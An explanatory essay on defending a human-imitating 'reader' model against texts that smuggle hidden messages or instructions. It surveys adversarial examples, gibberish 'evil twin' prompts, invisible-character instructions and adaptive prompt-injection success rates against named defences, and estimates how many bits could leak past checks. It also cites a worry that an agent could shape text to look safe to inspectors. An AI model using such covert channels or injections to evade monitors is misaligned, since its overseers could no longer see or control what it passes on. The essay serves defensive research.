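Nearly all the training labels look wrong to a person, yet the new classifier labelled 63.3% of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original collection. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong answer. A classifier trained on this version still labelled 43.7% of the normal photographs correctly. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labelled class.

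Text could contain such patterns too, like the choice between "began" and "started" that predicted how managers at two different companies replied.

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that an attack on one model often works on another because models trained on similar data learn similar patterns. But this doesn't account for every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes these patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of parameters. A second reader might well share the first one's patterns, but probably not its bugs.

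If people also responded to these patterns, a reader model that did so would be imitating them correctly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed images to fool ten classifiers at once and showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. The changes influenced what people thought they had seen.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) then removed the time limit. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants compared two almost identical versions of a picture and chose, say, the more cat-like one. Their choices matched the models' about 3–7 percentage points more often than chance.

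Other results conflict. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate how a machine will label adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as which images and answer options people saw.

The effect on people seems to be real but small. If people lean 5 points towards one answer, very little information leaks, whereas a model that reliably switches its answer leaks one full bit of information. So a reader that reacts strongly to these patterns is mostly not imitating people.

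### Text that only a model can read

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found something similar in text. For each of 100 ordinary requests, such as one to describe how stars form, they had the model Vicuna 7B write 100 answers. A search program then repeatedly changed the tokens of a new prompt to make those answers as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the model's answers to the original request and its answers to the new prompt.

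The resulting "evil twins" were mostly gibberish to people, but Vicuna responded to them much as it did to the originals. For the request about stars, the divergence was 4.4, compared with 16.3 for a clear English question that GPT-4 had reconstructed from the answers. Some twins kept a key word or two, so a person might have guessed the topic.

Many twins also worked on models that the search did not use. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave full marks to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

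Those models are now very old. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4o, in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of short passages that two small models could translate back into English, then asked other models questions about the passages. On simple questions, these models were right 80% of the time with the garbled text and 98% with the original. The models were still right 54% of the time when the researchers just shuffled the original words and added symbols, so recognisable words explain part of the result.

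This is similar to the first failure in the list. A reader model might restate a message in plain English when a manager would take it for a corrupted file. To train the model not to do this, developers would need to include garbled reports and people's puzzled replies to them in the training data.

Invisible characters are a simpler method. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on instructions written in them. Across 8,308 outputs, the models complied much more often when they could use tools. Telling them how to decode the text raised compliance by as much as 95 percentage points. The reader doesn't need tools, and a person would notice decoding instructions in a status report, so these figures probably overstate the risk to a well-designed reader.

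Developers could reject any text that looks unlike human writing. This would stop most gibberish, but it might also stop honest reports. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that many leading models use constructions that English grammar allows but that are unusual in human language. A reader trained on human writing may therefore encounter unfamiliar language even when nobody is attacking it. The filter would also miss some attacks. When Melamed and colleagues penalised text that didn't read fluently, the twins were less accurate, but they still came closer to the original than GPT-4's version in 81% of cases.

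### Imitative generalisation

Imitative generalisation, an alignment proposal from 2020, relies on a similar search, but the developers run it, looking for a text that a human-imitating model can use. They aim to get human judgement on questions that depend on more data than a person can read.

Suppose every husky in a collection of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A classifier might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on a husky on grass. A person would find it far more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. To make use of this judgement, developers look for a text of instructions, z, that maximises

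log Prior(z) + Σ log f(y|x,z),

where the sum runs over the labelled examples, x is a photograph and y is its label. Prior(z) is a model's estimate of how plausible people would find the instructions. The model f imitates people who have read z, and f(y|x,z) is the probability that they would give the photograph x the label y. Real people then use the best z to label new photographs, and another model learns to imitate them.

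Without the first term, this would be almost the same search that produced the evil twins. It could find a text that works on f and would be useless to a person. The proposal has three safeguards against this:

- The prior gives implausible texts a low score.
- As the search proceeds, developers keep asking people about the texts it is currently considering, and retrain both imitators on the answers.
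- Real people have to use the finished text, so gibberish that only f can follow would fail at this stage.

The third safeguard is weaker if z is very long. To hold everything a neural network has learned, z might have to be about as large as the network, and people would then need AI help to use it.

The proposal also guarantees good behaviour only on average. In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that a model could give catastrophic answers so rarely that it would probably give none during training. The respondent conceded this and described the goal as reducing the problem to ordinary robustness, which some form of adversarial training might then solve. Another commenter worried that an agent with its own aims could shape the learned text to look as safe as possible to anyone inspecting it.

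The second safeguard would also suit the human-like reader. Developers could regularly collect people's replies to the sender's latest texts and train the reader on them. Unlike co-training, this rewards the reader only for imitation. But this training comes too late if the sender needs an adversarial text to work only once.

### Prompt injection against the reader

A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material a model is supposed to process, such as an email or a web page. It causes the second failure in the list. Researchers have tested it mainly on assistants and agents that can take actions, and the results may not carry over to a model trained on managers' replies. But a reader built from such an assistant could still follow instructions in the text it reads.

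Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden output. Most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks were adaptive: the attacker tried an input, saw how the system responded and improved the next attempt. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

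| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasises or repeats the trusted instructions | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | 71% |
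| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

Fixed lists of known attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. People were better attackers than programs. The more than 500 participants in a competition beat the defence in every scenario, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the subset of scenarios where the researchers compared it with human attacks.

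*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found a large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tried more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed every secret the researchers had planted.

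Only ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it held up as a defence. It let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The code could search for the secrets because the researchers had planted them. A warden can't search for a hidden message he doesn't know, but he can use code to restrict the form of the reply, for instance by accepting only four approved replies. No prompt injection can then get more than two bits per reply past the check.

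Adaptive attacks also need feedback, so a sender that never sees how the reader responds can't improve its attempts this way. However, hiding the responses means the reader can't ask the sender follow-up questions. The developers would also have to keep the reader's parameters secret, since a sender with a copy could practise on it.

### Cleaning the text

The easiest defence is to normalise the text by removing or replacing every character outside an approved set before the reader gets it. This matters because, as *Out of Sight* (2026) explains, a language model receives characters as tokens whether or not a screen displays them.

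A list of approved characters is safer than a list of banned ones. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found that 130 were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Other programs may display some of them, so no single list of invisible characters is right for every program.

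Normalisation does little harm to English status reports but more to emoji and to text in languages such as Persian and Hindi, which use some invisible characters legitimately. It also does not remove messages written in ordinary letters, such as synonym codes, fluent instructions and many evil twins.

Developers could go further and have a trusted program draw the text as an image, then give the reader only the image. The reader would then see roughly what a person sees, and invisible characters would have no effect. This takes more computing power, and the reader may misread some words or numbers.

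It also exposes the reader to the weaknesses of image models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that one kind of adversarial image fooled GPT-5.5 in 64% of cases, and in 70% when the model reasoned at length first. Some models also judged harmful images safe and described them as innocent scenes, which is the third failure in the list. Those attackers could adjust individual pixels, but a sender can choose only the characters if the developers' own program draws the text, and it is unclear how much of the weakness would remain. The result applies more directly if the reader accepts charts or screenshots from the sender.

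### Training the reader on attacks

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes adversarial training and its variants as the most widely used defences against small, deliberate changes to images. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of

max L(x + δ),

where L is the loss and the maximum is over all the changes δ that the attacker may make to the example x. In practice, a program searches for the worst change to each example, and the model trains on the result.

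The search for new attacks has to continue throughout training. MetaSecAlign was trained on attacks prepared in advance, and Nasr and colleagues point out that this approach had already failed for images. Searching for new attacks during training does make image models more robust, but only against the kinds of change the search covers.

For text, no simple rule separates the changes people would ignore from those that matter to them. The human-like reader poses an extra difficulty because the right response to each attack is whatever a person would write. Developers would have to collect human replies to many strange texts, and collect more whenever the search found a new kind of attack.

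Robustness also doesn't guarantee human-like responses. All four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues attacked had been adversarially trained. Among 17 other classifiers, those that better resisted pixel changes did not agree measurably more with people.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) looked at attacks that fooled a classifier which examines each image at several resolutions. Fairly often, the changes to the images affected what people saw too. A similar attack on the reader would be less of a concern, since people would also notice the change.

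### Several readers

Developers could give each text to several readers built from unrelated models and pass on a response only if the readers agree. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use signals an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as disagreement between models.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) supports using unrelated models. It tested whether token strings optimised by a search against a small Qwen model also worked on other models. They worked about 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an attack that works on one reader has an independent 2% chance of working on each of two others, it works on all three once in 2,500 attempts.

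Different models' failures are probably not independent. One set of strings worked 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more than half of the evil twins worked on most of the models that Melamed and colleagues tried. A sender could also optimise its text against several models at once. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work in which images that fooled five models were more likely to fool a sixth.

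Each additional reader requires more computation, and agreement is hard to define for free-form replies. Two managers would rarely write the same sentence, so the method works best when the reader chooses from a short list. Withholding a response also sends a signal, so a sender that can make the readers disagree can send one bit by choosing whether to do so.

### Spot checks against real people

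In a spot check, people respond to a random sample of the sender's texts without seeing the reader's responses, and developers compare the two sets of responses. Of these defences, only spot checks directly measure whether the reader responds as people would.

Checking only a sample of texts works poorly against rare attacks. Suppose developers check 1% of texts and the sender needs 13 adversarial reports to leak a 256-bit key at 20 bits per reply. The developers have about a 12% chance of checking at least one of the 13. If the reader repeats the whole key in a single reply, the chance falls to 1%. Developers can improve these odds by also checking every text on which several readers disagree.

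Simple judgements are cheap to collect. Reznik and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $240 for 10,080 judgements (2.4 cents each). Written replies to reports would cost much more, at $1 each if they took two minutes and paid $30 an hour. Checking 1% of 100,000 reports a day would then cost $1,000 a day.

One person per text may also be too few. In the image experiment, two people who saw the same picture agreed only 81% of the time, so a single mismatch between the reader and a person is weak evidence that the reader responded as no human would. With ten people per text, developers could tell an unusual response from one that nobody would give, but the daily bill in the example would rise to $10,000.
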